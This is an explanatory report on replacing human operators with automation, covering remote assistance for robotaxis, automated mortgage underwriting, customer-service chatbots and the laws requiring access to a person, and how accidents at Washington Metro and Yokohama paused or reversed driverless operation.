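- *FleetScape* (2026), a study of inspection drones, measured about 263 seconds between the times a drone needed its pilot. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 for the pilot to grasp the situation. If every call took that long, one pilot could handle about seven drones. Other kinds of call took different amounts of time, and the study went on to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

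Waymo's ratio is higher than any of these. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, but the fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, so the number on the road per agent is lower.

Waymo's agents answer requests from a shared pool, usually within seconds, and then take the next request from any car, so they aren't watching 43 cars each. The car does all the driving and can reject their advice. Waymo said in reply to an inquiry by Senator Edward Markey that cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. Waiting delays a car that keeps moving much less than a truck stopped in front of a rock, so an agent can safely serve more cars.

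*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven American companies he asked, including Waymo, refused to say how often their remote staff intervene. But the size of Waymo's staff limits how much help its cars can get. Waymo has 70 agents on duty at all times, who together work 11,760 hours a week, and its cars provide more than 400,000 rides in that time. The agents therefore spend an average of less than two minutes per ride, even counting their idle time and the time they spend dealing with collisions and the police.

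Someone who drives a vehicle remotely can handle only one at a time and needs a fast, reliable connection. Most of the companies say their staff never do this. The main exception is Tesla, whose staff may, according to its letter to Markey, take over a stopped or very slow car as a last resort and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph but says it has used the tool only in training. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless lorries, told Markey that if nobody answers a request, the lorry should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. This design makes a long queue of requests much less dangerous, although the waiting vehicles can still block traffic.

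Wrong advice can cause accidents too. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from a remote agent. The car could reject bad advice, but it did not do so in this case. An agent who spends a few seconds on each request may have little time to notice something the car has missed.

Waymo's ratio will probably keep changing. Its fleet had reached roughly 4,000 cars by October 2026, and it reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty at any time. Waymo expects to need fewer agents per car, because its cars make fewer requests per mile as the software improves. But if each agent covered twice as many cars and a fault made every car call at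 once, the calls would take twice as long to clear.

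## Credit decisions: rules that replaced the loan officer's judgement

Loan officers traditionally decided whether to lend to an applicant, how much, and on what terms. For mortgages, they passed the file to an underwriter who judged the risk. Automated underwriting is software that recommends or makes these decisions instead.

### From an application to a score

A scorecard gives an applicant points for facts that went with repayment in the lender's past loans. This invented one is for a $5,000 loan:

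| Fact | Points available | First applicant | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in the past two years | None 50, one 25, more 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Share of credit card limit in use | Under 30% 40, up to 70% 20, more 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Time in current job | Two years or more 25, less 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Debt payments | Under a third of income 15, more 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 105 | 85 |

The lender approves anyone with 100 points or more, refuses anyone below 80, and refers the rest to an underwriter. The software therefore approves the first applicant, despite a new job and heavy debts, and an underwriter decides on the second.

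The cutoffs depend on profit. Suppose the lender earns $400 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on one that isn't. It breaks even when ten borrowers repay for each one who defaults. If 80 points means odds of 10 to 1, and every further 20 points doubles the odds, then:

*odds of repayment* = 10 × 2^((*score* − 80)/20)

The first applicant's odds of repaying are about 24 to 1, which gives an expected profit of about $220. The second applicant's odds are about 12 to 1, and the expected profit is about $59. A $40 underwriter's review would use up most of that $59, so it is worthwhile only if underwriters can predict fairly well which borrowers in the middle band will default.

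In the mid-1990s Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, used a scorecard that added up "risk units" and passed loans with 15 or fewer. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) gives some hypothetical examples. A borrower whose debt payments took more than half their income got 30 units, but an excellent credit score removed 16, so the loan passed with 14. Another borrower had low debt payments but a mediocre credit score, and failed with 17. A traditional limit on debt payments of 36% of income would have stopped the first loan but not the second.

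### Copying underwriters, then beating them

Stores, finance companies and card issuers used scorecards well before mortgage lenders did. In 1989 Fair, Isaac and Company introduced the modern FICO score, a general-purpose rating based on a person's credit record. It helped transform credit card lending, but many mortgage lenders doubted it would work for loans backed by a house.

Some lenders tried to program computers to copy their underwriters instead. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, introduced such a system in 1993, with rules based on its experts' decisions. It wanted each employee to handle more loans because a refinancing boom had left it short of underwriters. But underwriters relied on intuition for marginal cases, and programmers struggled to turn that into rules.

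The underwriters' judgement was also less reliable than it seemed, because defaults are rare. An underwriter who approves 500 loans a year with a 1% default rate sees only five defaults from each year's work, too few to learn whether a large down payment makes up for a poor credit record. Freddie Mac, which could study far more loans, found that borrowers with FICO scores below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660.

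Freddie Mac then compared the two methods on about 1,000 loans it had bought from one lender. Foote and colleagues describe the test, drawing on a 2000 article by John Straka. Staff scored 700 of the loans with the worksheet in a few hours, while underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Each method passed about half the loans, but often different ones. Over the next three years, loans that failed the worksheet had almost three times the foreclosure rate of those that passed. Loans that the underwriters rejected performed about the same as those they accepted.

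Freddie Mac later ran the same loans through its underwriting software. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) gives the results for the 1995 version. A rate of 1 means a group fell 90 days behind on payments as often as the whole sample.

| | Underwriters accepted | Underwriters had doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Software accepted | 24% of loans, rate 0.21 | 21% of loans, rate 0.21 |
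| Software had doubts | 28% of loans, rate 1.75 | 28% of loans, rate 1.52 |

Once the software had sorted the loans, the underwriters' opinion added nothing useful. The software's 2000 version accepted 87% of the loans, and their rate was still below average, at 0.70.

Gates and colleagues worked for Freddie Mac, which was selling the software. The test also put the underwriters at a disadvantage, because other underwriters had already approved every loan in the sample. The sample therefore probably lacked the most obvious bad risks, which underwriters may be good at spotting.

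### Two buyers, two systems

In 1995 Freddie Mac released its software, Loan Prospector, and its rival Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter. If Loan Prospector accepted a loan, Freddie Mac would buy it without further analysis. A person did more checks on the rest.

Lenders could still underwrite by hand, but the two buyers made that increasingly unattractive. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that lenders had to use the buyers' own systems to sell them certain loans, because the systems applied secret rules looser than the published ones. Loan Prospector sometimes accepted borrowers whose debt payments took up to 72% of their income. A lender that kept to the old limits would have had to turn away borrowers a competitor could approve.

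Even so, adoption took several years. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in late 1995, and lenders also had to pay for equipment and training. One lender said, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Neither buyer accepted the other's system, so a lender that wanted to sell to both had to pay for both systems. Use of the systems rose sharply in 1998, when a refinancing boom would otherwise have forced lenders to hire many more underwriters.

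| Year | Fannie Mae purchases through its system | Freddie Mac purchases through its system |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 9% | 22% |
| 1998 | 22% | 36% |
| 1999 | 39% | 50% |
| 2000 | 56% | 56% |
| 2001 | 59% | 62% |

These figures come from the companies' annual reports. They understate automation because both buyers also let some large lenders use other software. In 2023, lenders used the two systems for about two-thirds of new American mortgages.

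The software sped up decisions much more than it sped up the whole loan process. Gates and colleagues report that it cut the time to process an application from days or weeks to minutes. But borrowers still have to wait for other steps, such as a valuation of the house. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compared early users of Loan Prospector with similar lenders and found that the time from application to closing fell by only 3.6 days, while refusals came 11.3 days sooner. Foote and colleagues found that the time to refinance fell by more, about ten business days compared with before 1995, but their figure includes the effect of every other improvement lenders made.

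Fannie Mae, which had an interest in reporting a high figure, claimed that automated underwriting saved up to $1,500 a loan. In *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization*, Passmore and Sparks (1997) expected savings mainly on low-risk applicants, because risky ones might still need expensive checks.

### Loan officers without the decision

In 2013 Frey and Osborne judged the work of loan officers fully automatable, but the occupation has survived. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of American loan officers at roughly 230,000 in 1998, including loan counsellors, and about 370,000 in 2006. The number fell to about 300,000 by 2012, after the housing market collapsed, and stayed around or somewhat above that level for the rest of the decade. Employment followed the amount of lending much more closely than the spread of software.

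These totals are a poor measure of how many people still decide on loans, because they combine people who approve loans with people who mostly sell them. A mortgage loan officer today finds customers, explains the options, collects pay slips and bank statements, and enters the application. Underwriters verify the documents and handle the cases that the software refers to them. As with the weavers, cheaper processing may have helped create more of this work, but low interest rates and rising house prices also increased lending.

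Some lenders have removed people from credit decisions and then brought them back. A Chinese company that lends to small businesses relied on human experts from 2016 to 2020 and on AI alone from 2021, according to slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man*. In mid-2023 it returned the decision to loan officers, who now start from the AI's recommendation.

### Experiments on human judgement

The strongest evidence for removing people comes from car loans. One of the ten largest American car lenders randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human underwriters or an algorithm. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2020) found in *Rise of the Machines* that the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The drop in defaults is relative, so a default rate of 10% would fall to about 9.3%. The algorithm's loans also carried higher interest rates, so better prediction was not the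 only source of the extra profit.

The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but that people did much worse than the algorithm on risky and complex ones. This casts doubt on the usual practice of automating the easy cases and referring the hard ones to a person.

An experiment on trade credit, which suppliers extend to business customers, produced results more favourable to human judgement. Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, studied lenders that already used a computer-generated credit score. They gave a randomly chosen half of these lenders a slider to adjust the score using their own judgement. According to the summary in Sutherland (2021), *Technology is changing lending*, late payments fell more and customers placed larger orders when lenders departed from the model's recommended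 credit line. The slides for *Rise of the Machines* describe the improvement as incremental.

In the car loan experiment, people competed with the algorithm, while in the trade credit experiment they could correct it. A supplier may also know something that isn't in the data, such as that a customer has just lost a big contract. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the study of the Chinese lender, supports this explanation. Loan officers added more profit when decisions used more "soft" information, which is hard to record as numbers, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's.

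The algorithm will probably do better than a person when a case is hard because many facts in the file interact, but if it is hard because an important fact is missing from the file, a person who can find that fact has the advantage.

ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when researchers encouraged them to question the AI's advice instead of accepting it automatically.

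People may also be useful when conditions change. Sarah Khoei compared automated and human underwriting of car loans made around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Automated underwriting did better in stable times, but human underwriters did better after the pandemic began, probably because the models were trained on data from a different economy. This may explain why some lenders still depend mainly on human underwriters. The evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison, because it relies on borrowers just above and just below credit score thresholds, where lenders tend to switch between the two methods.

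### Reasons for refusal and human review

American law entitles a refused applicant to an explanation but not to a human reviewer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender generally has 30 days to respond to a completed application, and a refused applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons. Saying that the score was too low isn't enough. With a simple scorecard, the lender can look up where the applicant lost the most points. This is much harder with a model in which hundreds of variables interact, but the law makes no exception for complicated software. The right to reasons is in the Act itself, so regulators can't abolish it without Congress.

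EU law goes further. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A lender can still automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract or the applicant explicitly consents, but the applicant can then ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Lenders often buy scores from credit bureaus. SCHUFA, Germany's largest, argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee routinely approves whatever the score suggests.

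The rules are still changing. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR to make clear that a company may automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it. A new EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever a credit check involves automated processing, even if a person makes the final decision.

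These rights preserve some work for people, but possibly not much. If a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year, 1% of them ask for a review, and each review takes half an hour, the work comes to 500 hours, or about a quarter of one full-time job.

### Is the software fairer?

Supporters of automated underwriting say it prevents underwriters from treating applicants differently because of race, a serious concern in the 1990s, when Boston Fed research drew attention to discrimination in mortgage lending. More accurate software can also let lenders accept more people. Gates and colleagues ran the 2002 applications through successive versions of Loan Prospector and found that the acceptance rate for low- and moderate-income households rose from 51.8% with the 1995 version to 83.4% with the 2002 version. But acceptance rates also rose for better-off households, so looser standards may explain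 part of the increase.

Critics answer that a model trained on past lending can reproduce past inequality without using race. For example, people whose families had less access to banks tend to have shorter credit records. Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) pointed out that the software ignored rent and utility payments and could not assess people with little or no credit history. Applicants also can't inspect the formula, though they couldn't inspect an underwriter's reasoning either.

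The Philadelphia Fed's *Discrimination in Mortgage Markets* (2022) concluded that automated underwriting seems to reduce discrimination but not eliminate it. The software can therefore be fairer than the underwriters it replaced and still be unfair to people whose records don't reflect how reliably they pay.

### Automated approval and the housing bust

Automated underwriting spread just before the American housing boom of the 2000s, which ended in millions of foreclosures. The software probably didn't approve most of the worst loans. Lenders typically still underwrote the riskier kinds of subprime mortgage by hand in 2006, according to Credit Slips. The software depended on accurate inputs, but mortgage applications overstated incomes by 15 to 20% in 2005 and 2006, according to one study that Foote and colleagues cite.

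It may still have helped to push up house prices by letting people borrow more. Foote and colleagues doubt this, reasoning that looser limits on debt should mainly help people with low incomes relative to the loans they want. New mortgages followed that pattern in the 1990s, but in the 2000s they grew at about the same rate across all income groups. They think buyers at every income level, and their lenders, expected prices to keep rising.

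Johnson and Tzur-Ilan disagree. They compared lenders that used Loan Prospector, which applied new statistical rules from the start, with lenders that used Desktop Underwriter, which at first mostly automated the old ones. Lenders generally chose the system of the company they already sold loans to, so the choice had little to do with local house prices. After 1994, Loan Prospector's early users made larger loans relative to income than Desktop Underwriter's did, at all income levels. If the new rules expanded credit for everyone, uniform growth across income groups in the 2000s doesn't rule them out as a cause.

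House prices also rose faster where Loan Prospector's early users had more of the market. An additional market share of 4.4 percentage points went with a 1.8% larger rise in prices over three years. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan extend that result to the whole country and calculate that the two systems could account for a 16% rise in prices between 1993 and 2005. The local estimate is fairly convincing, because prices in these areas had not been diverging before the software arrived. The national estimate is much more speculative, because it assumes that later users had the same effect as the first few and that lenders could find the extra money without raising interest rates.

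## Customer service: phone menus, chatbots and the demand for a person

People who phone a company usually notice when a machine answers, whereas a borrower may never learn whether a person or a program approved a loan. Customers can hang up, demand a person or take their business elsewhere, so companies that cut customer service agents have met resistance that mortgage lenders mostly avoided.

### How a phone menu handles a call

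Interactive voice response (IVR) is software that answers a phone call, prompts the caller for a request, and either handles it or transfers the call to someone who can. At large companies, it took over some of the routing that switchboard operators used to do.

When a caller presses a key, the phone sends two tones at once, one for the key's row and one for its column. The 7 key combines tones of 852 and 1,209 hertz. The software recognises the pair and follows that branch of the menu. If the caller speaks instead, the software turns the sound into text and estimates how likely each possible request is. For "my card's gone", it might assign 90% to a lost card and 6% to a late delivery. If the top estimate is high enough, the software can block the card without an agent or put the caller in a queue for agents who handle lost cards. Otherwise it prompts the caller again or transfers the call.

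Chatbots do much the same job in writing. Older ones matched each message to a prepared answer. Those built on language models write their own replies, and some can also issue refunds or change orders. Chatbots that take such actions without a person approving each step are AI agents.

### What containment counts

A contained contact is one that ends in the automated system without reaching a person, and the containment rate is the share of contacts that end this way. Software can easily record that no agent joined a call, but not why the call ended, so the rate includes callers who hang up in frustration as well as those who get what they wanted, such as their account balance. Companies also use the term "deflection" for steering people who would have called towards a website, an app or a bot.

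Suppose 1,000 customers contact a company about a problem. An agent costs $6 per contact, so using agents for all of them would cost $6,000. The company instead has a bot answer first, at 50 cents per contact. The bot transfers 400 customers to agents. It solves the problem for 350 of the other 600, while 150 call back later and insist on a person, and 100 give up. Twenty of those who give up leave the company, which loses $200 in future profit on each.

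| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| First contact with the bot (1,000 × $0.50) | $500 |
| Transfers to agents (400 × $6) | $2,400 |
| Apparent cost | $2,900 |
| Repeat calls through the bot to an agent (150 × $6.50) | $975 |
| Lost customers (20 × $200) | $4,000 |
| Full cost | $7,875 |

Assuming that agents would have solved every problem and kept every customer, the bot loses $1,875, although it seems to save $3,100. The containment rate is 60%, but the bot solved only 35% of the problems. The result depends mostly on how many customers leave. If only ten left, the bot would save $125.

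Managers could count a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't contact the company about it again within, say, a week. That would identify the 150 customers who called again but not the 100 who gave up. The company would have to contact those 100 to find out what happened. Even then, its accounts would leave out the time customers lost, because the company doesn't pay for it.

The way suppliers charge also affects how readily a bot hands a customer over to a person. Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges clients for conversations that a bot starts and a person finishes, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). Zendesk therefore has a financial reason to make handovers rare.

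### From GetHuman to today's surveys

In 2005 Paul English, an American software entrepreneur, published a list of the keys to press and words to say to reach a person at large companies. Other callers added to it, and it grew into a website called GetHuman. A common trick was to press 0 repeatedly. Callers who learned such tricks could skip the menu even when it would have helped them, so at companies that hid the option to speak to a person, staff probably answered some calls the software could have handled.

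Surveys still find that customers strongly prefer people to automated systems. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites one in which 70% of Americans found it frustrating to deal with automated phone systems instead of live staff. In another, 81% of 594 consumers said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. AnswerConnect's *FCC Call Center Proposal Could Accelerate AI in Customer Service* (2026) reports that 83% of 6,000 consumers preferred a person, and that one in three would hang up on an AI system. AnswerConnect sells call answering by people, so it had an interest in that result.

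General survey questions like these don't show what people want for a particular task. Few customers would queue to ask a person for their account balance. In a 2017 *Harvard Business Review* article, Matthew Dixon and colleagues reported that 81% of customers tried to solve a problem themselves before contacting an agent. This is compatible with the other surveys, because many people who call have already tried the website, and a menu that offers the same information doesn't help them.

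Self-service also fails often, despite its popularity. A survey published in 2024 by the research firm Gartner found that self-service fully resolved only 14% of customers' issues, and only 36% of those that customers called very simple.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company that then had about 150 million customers, made the best-known claim for a language model in customer service. In a press release, Klarna (2024) said that its new assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, scored as well as human agents on customer satisfaction, and reduced repeat inquiries by 25%. It also said that customers resolved their requests in under two minutes, down from 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

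OpenAI published the same figures, but it supplied the model, so this is not independent confirmation. The figure of 700 agents also depends on some assumptions. If 700 people each worked 160 hours a month, each would have to complete a conversation about every three minutes to get through 2.3 million. If each conversation took a person 11 minutes, an agent would have to handle three or four at once. That is possible in written chat, but the estimate could change a lot with the number of chats per agent.

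The satisfaction scores aren't directly comparable either, because the assistant took straightforward requests and people kept the more complex ones, according to HubSpot's *What Klarna's AI Assistant Accomplished*. Equal scores could therefore mean that people did better, since their cases were harder. This division of work also means that Klarna never removed people from customer service altogether, though Fortune (2024) reported that the assistant had fundamentally changed how the company hired.

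In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting remote agents so that customers could always reach a person. It kept its assistant, though many reports treated the hiring as a reversal. That November Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million. Klarna's total workforce, counting all kinds of jobs but not contractors, had shrunk by 38% between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, and the new hiring did not restore it to its old size.

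### Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience at the Federal Reserve that AI could already do everything a customer support agent could. "It does not make mistakes," he added. The same month, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*.

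Commonwealth Bank of Australia said its bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, and its *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* says that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. The union took the case to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

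In August the bank told Information Age that it had been wrong to judge the 45 jobs unnecessary. It also conceded that workloads had increased, according to *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after Fair Work challenge* (2025). Nobody outside the bank seems to have published the call records, but an employer has little reason to invent such an admission.

The bank's own figure of 2,000 calls a week was too small to justify cutting 45 jobs anyway. If 45 agents each spent half of a 38-hour week on calls, that would be 855 hours in total, and 2,000 calls would fill those hours only if each lasted about 26 minutes. The bank may have expected the bot to take many more calls later, but in that case it was cutting the jobs before the calls had gone.

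The bank let the affected workers stay, move to another job or leave, according to The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*. The 45 posts were therefore available again, but they may not all have been filled. The reversal did not cover the other 45 jobs in the July plan.

### Employment, and AI that helps agents

Companies are still a long way from eliminating the job of customer service representative. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.8 million representatives in 2024 and projected a 5% decline by 2034, partly because of self-service and automation. The decline could easily be larger, because the projection relied on slow past trends and language models have improved quickly since.

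The best independent evidence on productivity comes from AI that assists agents, not from bots that replace them. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which agents could use or ignore. With it, agents resolved 15% more issues an hour, and less experienced agents gained the most. A company with a fixed number of issues could therefore handle them with about 13% fewer agents, without making any customer talk to a bot.

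### Laws on reaching a person

Governments have begun to require large companies to keep a person available:

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A person on request, normally within three minutes | In force, but companies have until 28 December 2026 to adapt |
| California's AB 1609 | A person within 15 minutes, or an appointment | Law since 28 September 2026, effective 1 January 2027 |
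| US Senate bill of 2025 | Disclosure of AI, and transfer to a US call centre on request | Not passed as of June 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposals | English proficiency, and possibly transfer to US staff | Proposed in March 2026 |

New York City also proposed a rule in October 2026, according to PYMNTS.

Spain's law covers utilities, transport and other basic services, along with large companies in any consumer business. BOE's *Ley 10/2025, de 26 de diciembre* (2025) bans bots only as the sole means of contact, though Telecinco's *Atender llamadas en menos de tres minutos y prohibir contestadores automáticos* (2026) describes it as banning them. A bot may answer first if the caller can explain the problem and ask for a person at any point. The company must then answer 95% of such requests "on average" in under three minutes. The wording is unclear, but it does not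 guarantee every caller a person within three minutes. Banks and telephone companies mainly follow their own sector's rules.

El Día's *El Gobierno lo hace oficial* (2026) reports fines of up to €1 million. DigitalES, a Spanish technology industry association, objected that thousands of companies would have to overstaff their call centres to meet a standard like an emergency line's.

Under a standard queueing model, big call centres would need fewer extra staff than that implies. A centre that gets 600 calls an hour, each lasting six minutes on average, has about 60 in progress at a time. It needs at least 61 agents to keep up and about 65 to answer 95% of calls within three minutes. A centre with a tenth of the calls needs seven to keep up and nine to meet the target, which is proportionally a much bigger increase. The model assumes that calls arrive at a steady average rate, so it leaves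 out the surge after a power cut, when meeting the target would cost far more.

California's law applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An early version gave them five minutes to connect a customer to a person, according to Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), but the legislature extended the limit to 15 minutes. The June version let a business offer an appointment within one business day instead, and required only a "good faith effort" during business hours. GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) gives a maximum penalty of $10,000, while PYMNTS gives $5,000 per violation. Both figures would be right if the final law kept the June version's lower limit for a first violation.

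The Communications Workers of America, a union with members in call centres, sponsored the bill. Business groups argued in CalChamber's *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026) that the bill would raise prices and might make service worse.

A right to reach a person is weaker than a right to have a person review a credit decision, because the agent who answers may have no authority to change anything. Spain's law goes a little further by letting a dissatisfied customer ask for a supervisor.

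### Competing on price or on people

If customers contact a company twice a year on average, and replacing people with a bot saves $4.50 each time, the company can cut its price by 75 cents a month. Customers see the price when they sign up, but they may not discover how bad the service is until something goes wrong months later. If switching is difficult, a company with poor service can keep undercutting one that employs people to answer customers.

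Where customers can compare service or switch easily, a company can attract them by offering human staff. AnswerConnect sells human answering to other businesses, and Siemiatkowski has described contact with a person as a future "VIP" service. Such a premium service could preserve some jobs while most customers get a chatbot.

A law requiring companies to let customers reach a person protects agents' jobs only against competition from the companies it covers. Spain's law applies to foreign companies that sell there, but California's leaves smaller rivals free to rely on bots alone. Rules against overseas call centres can also leave American agents exposed to competition from AI. AnswerConnect warned the FCC that discouraging the use of these centres, without encouraging companies to hire Americans, would push companies towards AI.

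## What accidents did to operator removal

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank brought people back because automated service had disappointed customers or left the remaining staff with too much work. An accident that injures or kills people is a stronger reason to bring them back, and a regulator may require it. An accident usually makes managers and regulators raise their estimate of *F*, the term in the cost condition for the expected loss from failures.

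An accident could reverse automation, pause it or leave it unaffected. It reversed automation if people took back some of the work or the crew grew, and the change lasted. It paused automation if people took over temporarily or the service stopped, and the old arrangement later returned. It left automation unaffected if the same number of people kept doing much the same work, even if engineers changed the equipment.

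| Accident | What investigators mainly blamed | Who imposed the change | Effect on staffing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | A stuck valve, poor training and a confusing control room | Regulator | Larger minimum crews, still required at older plants | Reversed |
| Washington Metro, 2009 | Faulty train detection and a weak safety culture | The transit agency itself | Operators drove by hand for 15 years | Paused |
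| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Software that relied on one sensor | Regulators worldwide | Two pilots before and after | Unaffected |
| Yokohama, 2019 | A broken cable and unsafe vehicle design | The company, with the transport ministry checking | Staff on the trains for three months | Paused |

These labels can change. Anyone sorting the cases in 2023 would have put Washington under "reversed".

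### Fifteen years of manual driving in Washington

The Washington Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves between stations while an operator sat in the cab (GoA2). On 22 June 2009, a train in automatic mode hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the moving train.

The control system had failed to detect the stopped train. Equipment sends an electrical signal through the rails of each block of track to a receiver. A train's wheels short-circuit the signal, so the system treats a block as occupied when the signal doesn't arrive. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a stray signal had reached the receiver through a metal equipment rack and a shared power supply instead of the rails,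 so the block appeared empty. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* reports that the system was still commanding the moving train to travel at 55 mph when it hit the stopped one.

Within a day, the Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority (WMATA) told its operators to drive by hand. This was sensible, but it didn't bypass the faulty equipment. In the normal manual mode, the operator controls the speed and brakes, but the same track circuits set the maximum speed, so an operator facing the same fault would still have had permission to go at 55 mph. WMATA presumably hoped that someone actively driving would notice a stopped train sooner than someone monitoring an automatic one.

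WMATA already had a more direct remedy. After a near-collision in 2005, it developed a test that would have found the faulty circuit, but it never used the test across the whole system, according to *Safety Culture Communicator* (2011), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission case study.

WMATA called manual driving temporary. Greater Greater Washington's *While still working on train automation, Metro makes moves toward a new signaling system* explains why it lasted so long. WMATA restored automatic driving on the Red Line for a few months in 2015, then switched it off again. After a passenger's death and two derailments, managers prioritized track repairs. Many operators who had used automatic driving left the job, the signalling departments were understaffed, and new rules to protect track workers conflicted with the automatic system. In 2021 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission, a newer,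 independent regulator, found that WMATA had not begun the safety certification it needed.

Automatic driving returned to the Red Line on 15 December 2024, and trains soon began overshooting their stopping points. The GW Hatchet's *Metro expands weekend hours, automatic train operation* (2025) reports about 220 overruns on that line by April, compared with 144 on the whole network in 2023. About 38% of the overruns were by three or more cars, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail blocked from expanded use of ATO system*. Three cars are about 225 feet long, so some trains missed a large part of the platform.

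WMATA identified two possible causes, both involving cab buttons, one that stops automatic operation and another that cancels a station stop. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025) describes how WMATA changed its instructions and training in response. After fifteen years of manual driving, Washington's operators had to learn how to work with the automatic system, the reverse of Bainbridge's worry that operators would forget how to run a plant by hand.

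In April 2025 the safety commission refused to let WMATA extend automatic driving, then approved it for the Green and Yellow lines on 20 May. Overruns on those lines were 37% lower in the first ten days than on the Red Line, though ten days of data from different lines is weak evidence. The remaining lines followed on 15 June, a week before the sixteenth anniversary of the collision.

No operator lost their job when automatic driving returned to Washington's Metro. Leon (2025), in *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines*, reports that operators still control the doors, make announcements, watch the track, and take over in bad weather and around track work. The accident therefore paused the automation of driving, but Metro was not removing operators from its trains.

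### Three months with staff on Yokohama's trains

Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line opened with staff on board in 1989 and began running unattended in April 1994, according to a set of papers from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, titled *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021). The Japan Times (2019) reported that an automated train in Osaka had malfunctioned and injured more than 200 passengers six months before the change, but the Yokohama company evidently went ahead.

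On 1 June 2019, a train with 25 passengers left the Shin-Sugita terminus in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at the end of the track at 25 km/h. Seventeen people were injured, twelve of them seriously. Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) reconstructs what went wrong:

1. A cable that carried the "outbound" command to the motors had been rubbing against a steel edge. It broke during an outbound trip, less than an hour before the accident.
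2. The motor controller kept the last direction in its memory, so the train finished that trip normally. The return trip used a different cable and also went normally.
3. At Shin-Sugita, the control system set the direction to outbound again. The command didn't reach the motor controller, which still had "inbound" in its memory.
4. The station equipment checked the direction through another cable, which was working and showed "outbound". It gave the signal to depart.
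5. The function that should have detected the train moving backwards depended on the broken cable too, so the brakes came on only at the buffer.

The controller's memory was standard on ordinary trains, which have drivers. The investigators concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to the difference between trains with and without staff. The train moved for about eight seconds before the collision, so a driver at the controls would probably have had time to stop it.

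The company restarted the service in stages, according to MLIT's *「鉄道における自動運転技術検討会」第３回* (2019). Drivers operated the service from 4 June, at first running about 60% of the usual number of trains. Automatic running resumed on 31 August with safety staff on board, and unattended running on 6 September with staff watching the platforms at both ends of the line.

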